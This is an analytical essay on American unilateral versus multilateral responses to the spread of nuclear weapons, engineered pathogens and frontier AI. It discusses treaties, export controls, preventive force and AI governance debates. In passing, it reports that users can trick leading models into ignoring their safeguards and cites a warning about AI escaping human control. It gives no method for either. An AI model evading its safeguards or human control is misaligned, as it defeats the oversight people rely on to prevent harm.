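# Acting Alone or Together Against the Spread of Extreme-Risk Technologies: The Role of the United States

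## Dangerous technologies and the ways a state can respond to their spread

An extreme-risk technology is one whose misuse or failure could kill very large numbers of people or cause irreversible damage. Nuclear weapons are the oldest example. Nine states held 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures reported in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Engineered pathogens are disease agents that someone has altered, for instance to spread more easily between people, and an outbreak can spread beyond the country where it began. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and its place in this group is disputed. The political scientist Robert Trager observed in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) that AI researchers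 agree that systems pursuing the wrong goals are dangerous but disagree about how dangerous they are.

Proliferation is the spread of such a capability to more states, firms, groups or individuals. As it spreads, more people might use the technology deliberately, and it could escape control by accident in more places. Spread is also hard to reverse. Writing about autonomous weapons, Trager points out that destroying existing capabilities and know-how may be much harder than keeping them from new hands. Some technologies spread more easily than others. Software can be copied, while building hardware on a large scale takes the resources of a large organisation.

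Governments have tried for centuries to limit how armies use particular weapons. The Hague Convention of 1899, for example, prohibited poison gas and bullets that expand in the body. Serious attempts to limit who may possess a technology in peacetime mostly date from 1945. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal to bring nuclear technology under international control through the United Nations, failed because the Soviet Union would not accept the strict monitoring and sanctions it required. Governments eventually agreed on narrower measures: limits on nuclear testing and a treaty against proliferation.

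### Four ways of acting alone

Unilateral restraint means that a state gives up or limits one of its own capabilities without waiting for others, as the United States did in 1969 when President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons. Unilateral denial means that a state acts alone to withhold technology, trade or finance from others, through export controls or sanctions. For example, the United States limited sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022.

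Unilateral force means attacking or sabotaging another state's programme, alone or with an ally, without authorisation from the UN Security Council. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2025), the United States attacked three of Iran's nuclear facilities on 22 June 2025, nine days after Israel began its own attacks. Finally, refusal or exit means declining to join a common rule or institution, or leaving it. In 2002, the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, its 1972 agreement with Moscow to limit missile defences.

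Judging all four kinds of action together as "unilateralism", as people often do, is misleading, partly because they fail for different reasons. Evidence that bombing does not work, for example, is almost no help in judging whether export controls do. Restraint does little about proliferation if nobody follows. Denial fails where there is foreign availability, meaning that the refused buyer can get the same technology elsewhere or make it. Force fails if the target rebuilds, and exit fails if the state loses more from other countries' new freedom than it gains from its own.

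The four also relate differently to global rules. A state can restrain itself well before any rule exists, or in a way that doesn't serve a rule's purpose. Trager gives the example of a US Defense Department directive that commits the department to keeping broad human command over autonomous weapons but does nothing to stop such weapons from spreading. Denial is sometimes a treaty duty. Article III of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), forbids every party to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless inspectors can keep track of the material. An official who refuses an export licence may thus be carrying out a common rule or overriding the wishes of every other supplier, and outsiders may be unable to tell which.

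Withdrawing from a treaty is often lawful. Article X of the NPT lets any party leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. Force is the hardest of the four responses to justify legally, because the UN Charter bars states from threatening or using force against one another, and governments that strike without Security Council authorization usually have to claim self-defence.

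Real policies mix these kinds of action, which makes it hard to assign blame or credit for the results. The United States, for example, left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, reimposed sanctions and later bombed Iran. Explaining how "unilateralism" affected Iran's nuclear programme requires identifying which of these actions was responsible.

### Ways of acting together

Joint action can involve anywhere from two governments to all of them. A deal between two states suits a technology that they almost entirely control. Russia and the United States hold about 90% of the world's nuclear warheads, so a bilateral treaty, New START, could limit the largest arsenals until it expired in February 2026.

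A supplier group is a small set of countries that produce a technology and agree on whom they will not sell it to. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, agree on common guidelines, and each enforces them through its own export laws. This arrangement requires agreement only among sellers. Buyers, who are not members, may see the group more as a cartel than as a safety measure.

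A universal treaty is open to every state but binds only those that join. The main one for nuclear weapons is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states those that had exploded a device before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and forbids them to pass weapons on or help others get them. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspection, but they keep a right to peaceful nuclear technology. Every party agrees to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

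The nuclear nonproliferation treaty has 191 parties, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026), but Israel, India and Pakistan have nuclear weapons and have never joined. The parties meet roughly every five years to review how the treaty is working, and the conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all ended without an agreed document. The parties are still bound by their obligations, but these failures are a poor sign for a regime (the treaties, bodies, rules and habits that together govern one technology) that depends on consent.

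The IAEA uses accounting and inspections, known as safeguards, to check whether states are diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 checks in the field at over 1,300 sites. But inspectors cannot force their way in, and AP reported that as of May 2026 Iran had not let them into the sites that the United States bombed. Trager also records, without endorsing, an older complaint that the nonproliferation regime, by sharing peaceful nuclear technology in return for promises, may have led some states to build weapons they would otherwise have gone without.

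The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, was the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole class of weapon. It prohibits states from developing, producing, stockpiling or transferring biological agents and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. Defensive research remains legal, as the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* notes. The BWC has no counterpart to the IAEA and no formal system for verifying, by inspection or technical means, that states keep their commitments. According to NTI, a Washington organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, one obstacle to verification is that any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry could make biological weapons.

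Trager has a less technical explanation for the gap. Some powerful states thought biological weapons were less effective than others they already had, so they could give them up without worrying much about cheating. Chemical weapons looked more useful on the battlefield, and the convention against them does provide for monitoring. The Soviet Union later violated the BWC on a large scale. Trager still thinks the ban has probably reduced the influence of biological weapons, since hardly any state will claim to own them and scientists cannot admit to working on them. But he concedes that nobody can say with much certainty what states would have built without the ban.

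Unlike a treaty, a Security Council mandate binds states that never agreed to it. The Council has primary responsibility for international peace and security, and under *Chapter V* of the UN Charter, all UN members must carry out its decisions. Substantive decisions need nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto them.

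The leading example on proliferation is resolution 1540, which the Council passed unanimously in April 2004. It requires every state to outlaw the acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by terrorists and other non-state actors, and to maintain effective border and export controls, regardless of which treaties the state has joined. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) observed at the time that this was quicker than negotiating a treaty. Enforcement is weak. The resolution does not authorise force, and its committee neither investigates nor prosecutes violations, according to the United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)*. By January 2023, 185 states had submitted a first report on their measures, which shows little more than that they responded.

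No comparable binding treaty covers frontier AI. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI and human rights for signature in 2024, but it sets no limit on what anyone may build and creates no inspectorate. Agreement has been difficult even on the narrower matter of lethal autonomous weapons. By December 2021, governments had discussed these weapons for eight years under a UN weapons convention. According to Trager, they barely managed to agree at that month's meeting on ten more days of discussion, even though most favoured rules.

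That outcome suggests a drawback of wide membership. Each state that joins an agreement closes a gap through which the technology could spread, but it also adds a government whose objections the others must meet or work around. Two powers can settle a text between themselves, whereas a single state can block one at a conference of 191 states that works by consensus.

### Why the United States is a special case

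Most states that fear proliferation have little choice but to act with others, since nothing they could withhold or threaten would make much difference. The United States has an outside option, meaning something it can secure without an agreement. American companies build many of the most capable AI models and design most of the leading AI chips, so Washington can cut off a large part of the supply. Much of the world's trade also runs on dollars and through banks that depend on access to the American financial system, so US sanctions can reach companies in countries that have not imposed their own.

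Alliances give the United States a gentler way to limit the spread of dangerous technologies. A state under American protection has less need for nuclear weapons, and Trager credits such security guarantees with easing the fears of countries that gave up the nuclear option. Allies are also natural partners in a supplier group. In the Security Council, the United States can veto any resolution that would bind it against its will, but China and Russia can also veto a mandate that Washington wants.

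Under the Constitution, a president may make treaties only "provided two thirds of the Senators present concur" (quoted in the U.S. Senate's *Advice and Consent*). If all 100 senators vote, 34 can block a treaty that the other 66 support. The Senate votes on a resolution of ratification, to which it may attach reservations, but the president completes the ratification.

The Senate can block a treaty as effectively by not acting on it as by rejecting it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), the Foreign Relations Committee may decline to act on a treaty, which, unlike a bill, does not lapse when a Congress ends. Between 1789 and 1990, the Senate approved more than 1,500 treaties and rejected only 21, but another 85 failed because it never acted on them. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 but has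 still not ratified it.

Presidents avoid the need for Senate consent by making most international commitments as executive agreements or non-binding instruments, as the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023) explains. From 1980 to 2000, the United States concluded 375 treaties through the constitutional process and 2,744 other agreements. A 1972 law requires the government to report executive agreements to Congress, and a 2022 amendment extended this requirement to some non-binding instruments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026).

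A commitment that rests on one president's decision is easier for the next president to drop. Treaties are also less secure than the two-thirds rule might suggest, because presidents have in practice withdrawn from them without a Senate vote, as in 2002. Other governments have reason to consider this risk when deciding what to give up in a deal with Washington.

### The question in dispute

Hardly anyone in this debate favours proliferation. The disagreement is over whether the United States would better reduce the world's exposure to it by acting alone, with a few partners, or through institutions open to all. A related claim is that each time the United States acts alone, it weakens the common rules on which everyone, including Americans, will later depend.

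Some hold that this damage is real and outweighs what acting alone achieves. Others answer that something other than the rules has kept the danger in check, and that waiting for agreement lets the least willing state decide. A third group would focus on supplier groups and bargains among the great powers, arguing that a handful of countries control most of what matters. The disagreement is partly about values, but much of it is about facts: whether states rebuild bombed programmes, whether a refused buyer finds another seller, whether rivals copy restraint or exploit it, and whether an institution can keep working after its strongest member leaves.

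## The argument that American unilateralism weakens global rules

Critics of American unilateralism argue largely from American interests. The United States cannot watch every laboratory and reactor itself, so it relies on other governments to follow rules. The critics think those governments become less willing or less able to follow them when the United States acts alone.

### Why a strong state might bind itself

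The political scientist John Ikenberry (2000) gave this view a theoretical basis in *After Victory*, which examines what the winners of major wars between 1648 and 1945 did with their new power. A winner can dominate other states, abandon them, or try to turn its temporary advantage into an order that outlasts it. Weaker states will not support such an order while they fear that the winner will dominate or abandon them.

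Ikenberry's solution is strategic restraint. The leading state joins institutions that limit how and when it can use its power, and in exchange weaker states commit to arrangements that suit the leader. The leader gives up some gains it could have won through pressure, while the weaker states give up the chance to wait for its decline and bargain for better terms. The United States made this trade on an unprecedented scale between 1944 and 1951, when it led the founding of the UN, NATO and the main international economic institutions.

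Ikenberry developed his theory to explain postwar settlements, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty rests on a similar exchange between the nuclear powers and everyone else. If the United States treats its own obligations as optional, other governments have reason to reconsider theirs. The theory fits nonproliferation less well than it fits NATO, because Ikenberry thinks democracies bind themselves more convincingly than other states do, and nonproliferation rules must also constrain China, Russia and Iran.

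Some scholars doubt that institutions restrain strong states at all. Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praises Ikenberry's book but is sceptical of its central idea, "binding institutions". The Nation's *Soft Sells*, a hostile essay on Ikenberry's work, argues that a dominant power never fully gives up dealing with weaker states one at a time. Ikenberry concedes that postwar America tried to tie others down while leaving itself as free as possible. If the rules never restrained Washington much, other governments presumably joined for different reasons, and they may mind less when Washington ignores the rules.

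In *Rogue Nation* (2003), Clyde Prestowitz, a trade official in the Reagan administration, put more weight on pride. He objected less to American policies on subjects such as trade, global warming, landmines and the war in Iraq than to the way Washington pursued them. He wrote that nations are "driven by a craving for dignity and respect" more than by gain or fear. If he is right, a government may refuse a rule that would benefit it simply because Washington tried to impose it, which Ikenberry's bargaining account would not predict.

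### The claim that racing harms the racer

Refusing rules may also hurt the country that refuses them. Abiri (2025) argues this about AI in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, attacks what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that developing AI a month sooner does more for national security than removing any danger through oversight would. A government that believes this plans to win first and write the safety rules afterwards. Abiri says the plan makes sense only if the lead lasts, regulation slows developers enough to matter, and arriving first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

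Abiri's strongest evidence is about how long a lead lasts. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China. Abiri reasons that if rivals catch up within months, a country that skipped safety work has accepted a permanent risk for a temporary advantage, and its adversaries soon have the same dangerous capabilities. But these figures are old for a fast-moving field, and users' preferences among chatbots may be a poor guide to military or scientific uses.

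Abiri relies mostly on evidence from other industries to assess whether regulation slows companies down. A British scheme that let financial companies test products under a regulator's supervision cut the time they needed for authorisation by 40%. But he also reports that the Dodd-Frank Act, an American banking law, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. The two cases suggest that much depends on how officials design a rule, but they don't show how much a safety requirement would delay a frontier AI developer.

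Rapid catching up is also a problem for Abiri's argument. If other countries will reach the same capabilities within months whatever Washington does, American safety rules protect people mainly from American systems. His argument gives a country a reason to restrain itself unilaterally during a race. It supports global rules only if other countries respond to what the United States does. The argument that they do has five steps, each of which could be true or false independently of the others.

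### Step 1: others refuse limits that Washington refuses

A government has an obvious reason to keep developing a technology while its main rival does. According to Abiri, Washington rejects a pause or strict international caps on AI, arguing that authoritarian competitors would ignore them. Beijing endorses responsible development in general terms but warns against any framework that might contain its progress. The agreements the two do sign require little of them. In Abiri's reading, the only firm commitment in the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at a British AI safety summit in 2023, is to meet again.

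Some of Prestowitz's own examples count against this step. Most of the world joined the treaty banning landmines and the International Criminal Court although the United States did not. China and Russia also stayed out of both, so perhaps the step holds only for rivals with a lot to lose. China has also regulated AI at home without waiting for the United States. Since 2023 it has required security assessments of generative AI services, and Baidu waited about six months for approval of its chatbot. But the Chinese government can relax such rules at any time, and it dropped a blanket licensing requirement from the 2023 measures before they took effect.

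The best test would be a case in which Washington first refused a limit and later accepted it, and China had cited the American refusal as its reason for staying out. If China then joined, that would support the claim that the refusal had kept it out. If China instead gave a new reason for staying out, the old one was probably a pretext.

### Step 2: leaving agreements makes later promises worth less

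A government that gives up a weapons programme usually bears the losses at once, while the benefits arrive over years. It therefore has to estimate how likely the United States is to keep its side of the deal. Suppose the government loses 6 units of value by making the concession, and gains 10 if Washington stays in the deal but nothing if Washington leaves. With an 80% chance that Washington stays, the expected benefit is 8 and the deal is worth taking. At 50%, the expected benefit is only 5, so Washington would have to offer benefits worth more than 12 or accept a smaller concession.

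Ikenberry argues that the kind of order a powerful state can build depends on its ability to make commitments. Brandon Toliver, a member of the US Air Force's headquarters staff writing in a personal capacity, makes a related argument about treaty exits. In Global Security Review's *Arms Control in an Age of Isolation*, he writes that President Trump's withdrawals from the Iran nuclear deal and the INF Treaty, which banned American and Russian ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, tended to alienate allies and embolden adversaries. But he says that Russian violations triggered the INF Treaty's collapse. Leaving because the other side cheated might even make American promises more credible, since it shows that Washington takes the terms seriously.

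If American withdrawals from agreements reduce other governments' trust, the terms of later deals should reflect this. Those governments would ask for more of their benefits in advance, or for guarantees that survive a change of president, and they would press Washington harder for these than they press other partners. If they keep accepting similar terms, either this part of the argument is wrong or they had already allowed for the risk before the latest withdrawal.

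### Step 3: institutions lose what only Washington supplies

Toliver also criticises cuts to American funding for arms control and the appointment of officials with little experience of it. He treats both as signals of weaker commitment, but the practical damage could matter more. Inspectorates depend on governments for money, and satellite images and intelligence from national agencies help them decide where to look. They also rely on governments to punish states that shut them out, and American sanctions are especially useful for this because the dollar is so widely used.

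The United States could do this damage without leaving a treaty, by no longer paying for it. It could also help an agreement it has not joined by continuing to supply intelligence.

One can check this step fairly easily by counting the inspections an agency carries out after a cut and measuring how long it takes to notice a violation. Toliver gives no such figures. Money is probably the easiest contribution for Europe, Japan or China to replace. If they make up the shortfall and inspections continue as before, the step fails for money, but it could still hold for intelligence and sanctions, which few other countries could match.

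### Step 4: American force gives others a precedent

When the United States claims a right to attack programmes it considers dangerous, it sets a precedent that other governments can use to justify attacks on targets of their own choosing. Ikenberry's *America's Imperial Ambition*, written during George W. Bush's war on terrorism, criticised ideas then circulating in Washington about preventive war. At the extreme, he wrote, they amounted to a "neoimperial vision" in which the United States would set standards, decide what counted as a threat and use force without accepting international constraints.

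Some governments say global rules are already weakening. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, told the Security Council in September 2025 that there was "an attempt to normalize use of force", according to an automatic transcript of the meeting, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). He did not name the United States, and his example was the recent fighting between Pakistan and India. China's vice-president, Han Zheng, told the General Assembly a year later that major countries should take the lead in following rules. Cooperativa's *China se presentó en la ONU como "fuerza estabilizadora"* (2026) reports that he also rejected unilateral military action that lacks Security Council authorisation and breaches the UN Charter.

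Some governments quote American justifications, but it is hard to show that they would otherwise have held back. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 without an American precedent. Better evidence that American attacks influence other states would be preventive strikes by states that had never carried one out, or weaker protests from third countries when such strikes occur. If neither appears in the years after an American attack, the precedent probably had little effect.

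### Step 5: states build what they cannot buy

A state that cannot buy a technology, or fears that its supplier will cut it off, may make its own. It then escapes the conditions that suppliers attach to sales, such as safeguards on nuclear exports. Abiri thinks American controls on AI chips have had this effect. He reports that Chinese companies stockpiled chips, got computing power through the cloud and sped up their own innovation. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reportedly spent $6 million on training a model comparable to OpenAI's o1, using chips less powerful than the best American ones, although its total costs were probably much higher. Abiri also cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies, which found that those affected by the controls spent more on research and filed more patents. However, higher spending does not show that a company can replace the technology it has lost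 access to.

China may also have intended to build its own technology anyway. Xi Jinping told Communist Party leaders in October 2018 to take "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies", four years before the main chip controls. But by then the United States had already cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE for several months, so the speech does not show what China would have done without American pressure.

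This step holds only if Chinese investment and output grow faster than before the controls and the products are good enough to replace American ones. If Chinese companies spend more but remain years behind, the controls have still delayed them. Allies that still have access to American technology may offer a clearer test, because they have no immediate need to replace it. If they start funding their own chips or models after seeing others lose access, a likely reason is that they distrust the supplier.

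### How China and other governments make the argument

China has made versions of this argument at the Security Council for years. In July 2023 its ambassador, Zhang Jun, accused "a certain developed country" of building "exclusive small clubs" and obstructing other countries' technological development, the South China Morning Post reported. His successor, Fu Cong, said in December 2024 that a small number of countries should not decide how the world governs AI, according to China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024). At the September 2025 meeting Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu objected to "high fences around a small yard", a phrase American officials had used for their own controls.

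The American position has given China much to respond to. At that 2025 meeting, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected "centralized control" of AI by international bodies. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports that in September 2026 he told the council that dialogue must not "drift towards global governance", and that Fu accused certain major powers of a "quest for digital hegemony". Two months later, Fu called for the UN to be the main channel for governing technology, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

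China would benefit from winning this argument whether or not it is correct. The chip controls fall mainly on Chinese companies, so a norm against "technological barriers" would help them directly. Beijing also wants a large role in writing any common rules. *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) credits Xi's 2023 initiative with charting the course for global AI governance.

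China's requests also differ from what many critics of the United States want. Ma said that AI should remain under human control and that states should prevent lethal weapons from operating without human intervention. He proposed no ceiling on frontier AI development and promised developing countries 200 training programmes on AI and the digital economy. Removing barriers to AI would probably spread it faster, which is the danger rules against proliferation are meant to reduce.

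Smaller countries make related complaints that are less obviously self-interested. At the same meeting, Sierra Leone's foreign minister objected that a few countries and private companies build and regulate most AI, and Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism". Neither blamed the United States by name. Both wanted access to the technology as well as a say in the rules, and a strict regime might deny them that access even if Washington joined it. Some of the resentment that Prestowitz describes could therefore remain even if American behaviour changed completely.

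### One cause or the main cause

One objection to the five steps is that regimes also fail for reasons unconnected with the United States, and this is true. The Soviet Union built biological weapons after joining the convention against them, to which the United States also belonged. Russia's representative told the Security Council in September 2025 that AI as a general topic hardly fitted the council's mandate, and that Western states had too many of its seats. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, points out that many UN procedures date from the age of telegrams and cannot keep up with AI.

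Whether these facts matter depends on which of two claims a critic is making. The smaller claim is that American conduct is one cause of weak rules, so the rules would be stronger if only the United States had behaved differently. The larger claim is that American conduct is the main cause, so most failing regimes would recover if Washington changed course. Soviet cheating, which American membership did not prevent, is evidence against the larger claim but does little to refute the smaller one, since rules can be weak for more than one reason. Abiri describes a similar reluctance to regulate in Washington and Beijing, and treats the rivalry between them, rather than American conduct, as the main problem.

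The smaller claim, that American conduct is one cause of weaker global rules, can still be false in a particular case. If Russia would have vetoed a proposal regardless, American opposition to it made no difference. But where the claim is true, it may be enough to justify a change of policy. The United States can change its own conduct, even though it cannot make UN diplomats work as fast as AI companies or guarantee that Russia keeps its promises. Critics still have to show that the damage exceeds what the United States gained by acting alone.

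## The argument for keeping American freedom of action

People who want the United States to keep its freedom of action think its main protection has been its own power rather than common rules, and that agreements limiting this power add to the danger. They make five arguments. Universal bodies settle on terms weak enough for every member to accept. Treaties restrain only the states that obey them. Some dangers develop faster than committees can respond. A democracy should answer to its own voters. And a country that shares control of a technology may give up the lead that keeps it safe.

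### American power as the guarantee

The columnist Charles Krauthammer (1990), in *The Unipolar Moment*, argued that the decline of the Soviet Union had left the United States as the only country able to decide a conflict anywhere in the world. He expected the greatest danger of the coming decades to be small, aggressive governments with weapons of mass destruction, which he called "Weapon States". His example was Iraq, which had just invaded Kuwait. Its oil paid for weapons and let its rulers govern without their people's consent.

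Krauthammer proposed a new system of export controls to deny such states advanced technology. Those that acquired the weapons anyway would have to accept strict outside control or risk forcible disarmament, and missile defences would guard against any weapons that escaped these measures. He thought only the United States could do this, "backed by as many allies as will join the endeavor".

He gave the United Nations almost no credit for the response to Iraq. Without American "leading and prodding, bribing and blackmailing", he wrote, nobody would have acted. He called the coalition "pseudo-multilateralism", in which a dominant power essentially acts alone and recruits others so that its actions look collective. If he was right, critics who say unilateralism damages collective security are defending something that never existed apart from American power. But he also described American secretaries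 of state and treasury flying around the world to ask for money for the deployment, which suggests that the partners did more than make the action look collective.

His forecasts have a mixed record. He named Argentina, Pakistan, Iran and South Africa as more developed countries that might one day build such weapons. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, but South Africa dismantled the bombs it had built and joined the NPT in 1991, and Argentina joined in 1995. American pressure may have influenced both, but nobody disarmed either by force. Krauthammer's claim that the only alternative to American dominance was "chaos" looks too strong.

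Twelve years later, Krauthammer (2002) wrote in *The Unipolar Moment Revisited* that American dominance had grown dramatically and that the problem of rogue states had become more acute. The Carnegie Endowment (2003) quoted his view that the United States should act as "the world's foremost anti-proliferator".

### Acting before the danger is certain

George W. Bush's administration turned a similar fear into doctrine in its National Security Strategy of September 2002. Lawyers had long accepted that a state may defend itself against an imminent attack, and usually looked for visible signs, such as an army massing at the border. The administration argued that terrorists and rogue states would give no such warning, because they could hide their weapons and deliver them secretly. It therefore claimed a right to act while the time and place of an attack were still uncertain. It would seek international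 support but act alone if necessary. The administration called this pre-emption, although attacking before a threat is imminent is usually called prevention.

The reasoning depends on comparing two mistakes. Suppose that ignoring a real weapons programme would do 20 times as much harm as attacking a country that has none, and that an attack on a real programme would always succeed and do no other harm. Attacking would then be the less harmful choice whenever the chance that the programme was real exceeded 1 in 21, or about 5%, so a committee that waited for proof would wait far too long.

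But a government that attacked every time it had a 5% suspicion would be wrong about 19 times in 20. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons stockpiles that turned out not to exist. Other governments can do the same calculation with their own estimates. The strategy warned them against using pre-emption as a pretext for aggression but did not propose anyone to judge whether they had.

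Speed matters for AI too, since UN procedures struggle to keep up with it, while a single government can move quickly. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic, an American AI company, demanding that it treat its newest models as subject to export controls, and the company withdrew them from public release. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute, describes the episode. It favours strict export controls but calls the letter very vague and says that no leading model could meet the letter's standard, since users can trick all of them into ignoring their safeguards. The government acted quickly, but its demand may have been poorly targeted. Joint action can also be fast when the main powers agree, as they did on resolution 1540.

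### Answering to one's own voters

John Bolton, who later became American ambassador to the UN, objected to the general growth of international rules more than to any one treaty. Bolton (2000), in *Should We Take Global Governance Seriously?*, divided the debate between "Americanists" like himself and "Globalists", who he said had used the end of the Cold War to advance their agenda in fields from human rights to military affairs. He thought the result belittled popular sovereignty and the Constitution and restricted what the United States could do at home and abroad. The concern is understandable, because voters cannot remove the members of an international committee as they can a president or a senator.

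Bolton also described treaties as political rather than legal obligations, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2006). This is hard to reconcile with his alarm about sovereignty, because a promise that does not legally bind the United States cannot take away much of it. He could reply that officials, courts and campaigners treat such promises as binding anyway. The need for Senate consent further weakens his complaint, at least for treaties, whereas a president can often impose export controls or order a strike without a vote in Congress.

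Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, applied the argument to AI at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026: "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He argued that rules should be local because they must serve the needs of particular people. He told other governments that putting their own people first did not mean joining international efforts that were either "purely symbolic" or a sacrifice of self-determination. He also said that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies from competition and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy, and that central control in the name of safety makes tyranny more likely. As a warning, he cited nuclear power, which he said could have brought abundance but went unused for decades.

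He repeated much of this at the Security Council on 23 September 2026. "A prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator," he said, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He said American representatives would regulate for Americans, and other governments should do the same for their own people. He added that the United States had worked with leading AI companies to test new models, set up clearinghouses to coordinate fixes for software vulnerabilities, and clarified how existing law applies to harmful uses. Anews reports that he concluded from these steps that there was no reason to pause development or constrain it with new global structures. His language differed little from Bolton's. The president had used the same vocabulary the day before, according to the headline of Roytburg (2026), *Trump calls AI oversight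 a 'globalist scheme'*.

The UN had not yet created anything like a global regulator. According to *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025), the UN's dialogue on AI lets governments express their views, and its 40-member scientific panel is to provide independent insights into risks and benefits. Rejecting either preserves little American freedom of action unless they are first steps towards something stronger, as Kratsios evidently fears.

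A more serious problem with national regulation is that an American law cannot stop an accident or an attack that begins abroad. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* gives the example of a pandemic caused by a pathogen that someone in another country made with AI's help. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, warned the September 2026 meeting of AI that escapes human control, a danger that "none can contain alone". Foreigners are likewise exposed to accidents and attacks that begin in the United States, and they cannot vote on how Washington regulates American companies.

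Kratsios and Krauthammer reach similar conclusions from nearly opposite premises. Krauthammer wanted the United States free to act because he thought the spread of dangerous technology was the gravest threat in the world. Kratsios wants AI to spread, provided that it is American, and in his speeches he mostly argues that fear of AI is a bigger problem than AI itself. In New Delhi he praised Trump for repealing limits on AI exports, and he announced new financing for developing countries and a programme to send technical volunteers abroad. His speeches therefore offer little evidence that acting alone contains proliferation.

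### Weak terms

The complaint about weak terms follows from how consensus works. One government might let inspectors into all its large data centres, another only into those it chose to declare, and a third into none. If all three must agree, there will be no inspections. Adding another government to a consensus cannot make the terms stricter and may make them looser. Majority voting would avoid this, but the reluctant government could then stay out.

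The United States is one of the governments reluctant to accept strong rules on AI. When a universal body produces weak rules, part of the reason may be that Washington would not accept stronger ones, so American officials cannot blame only other countries. A change in American policy might not be enough, however, because China has also resisted limits on its progress.

In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, a 2025 Lawfare article, Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute point out that people within a single country do not agree on what an "aligned" AI, meaning one with suitable aims and values, should look like. Agreement among countries with different beliefs would be harder still. McBride and Thierer also warn that limits on AI might restrict speech that the US Constitution protects. When they wrote, China had refused to sign even a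 non-binding text on military AI. These are good arguments against a treaty on AI's values, but they are less persuasive against a narrow treaty, such as a ban on models that help people make pathogens, because governments that disagree about free speech may still all want to avoid a pandemic.

### Cheating and verification

Dodge and Hochberg predict that China would sign an AI agreement and then break it. They argue that American law would force companies in the United States to comply, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China did. They add that China is behind in advanced models and the hardware to run them, so it would gain from slowing everyone else down.

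Their evidence about China comes from trade. They say Beijing has enjoyed access to foreign markets while using its power to escape the obligations that came with it. This is a reason for caution, but they give no example of China breaking an arms control treaty. Their examples of treaty-breaking are Germany after the First World War and the Soviet Union.

The German example is a poor argument against verification. As Dodge and Hochberg themselves say, the other powers knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the political will to respond. Better inspectors would have changed nothing. Without the treaty, those governments would have faced the same rearmament with less legal ground to object. Soviet cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, is a better example.

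AI may be harder to check than either. McBride and Thierer accept that monitoring can work for nuclear weapons, which often require components that are scarce, expensive or hard to move. To check an AI treaty, they say, inspectors would probably need deep access to models, data and companies' private code, which governments and companies are unlikely to grant. Dodge and Hochberg point out that one model can write a legal brief in the morning and draft a fraudulent email campaign at noon, with no visible change for an inspector to find. (A footnote discloses that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the part of their paper that contains this point.)

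This shows that inspectors would struggle to police how people use a model, but the equipment needed to train the most advanced models is easier to see. Dodge and Hochberg want Washington to control these inputs, including chips, chipmaking tools and access to cloud computing. They admit that current enforcement has gaps. Singapore charged three men in February 2025 over servers that allegedly contained restricted chips, and a Reuters review of more than fifty public tender documents found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services. If American officials could learn to track chips well enough to keep them out of China, inspectors could use some of the same methods to count chips under a treaty, though smugglers who can defeat the inspectors can probably defeat the export controls too.

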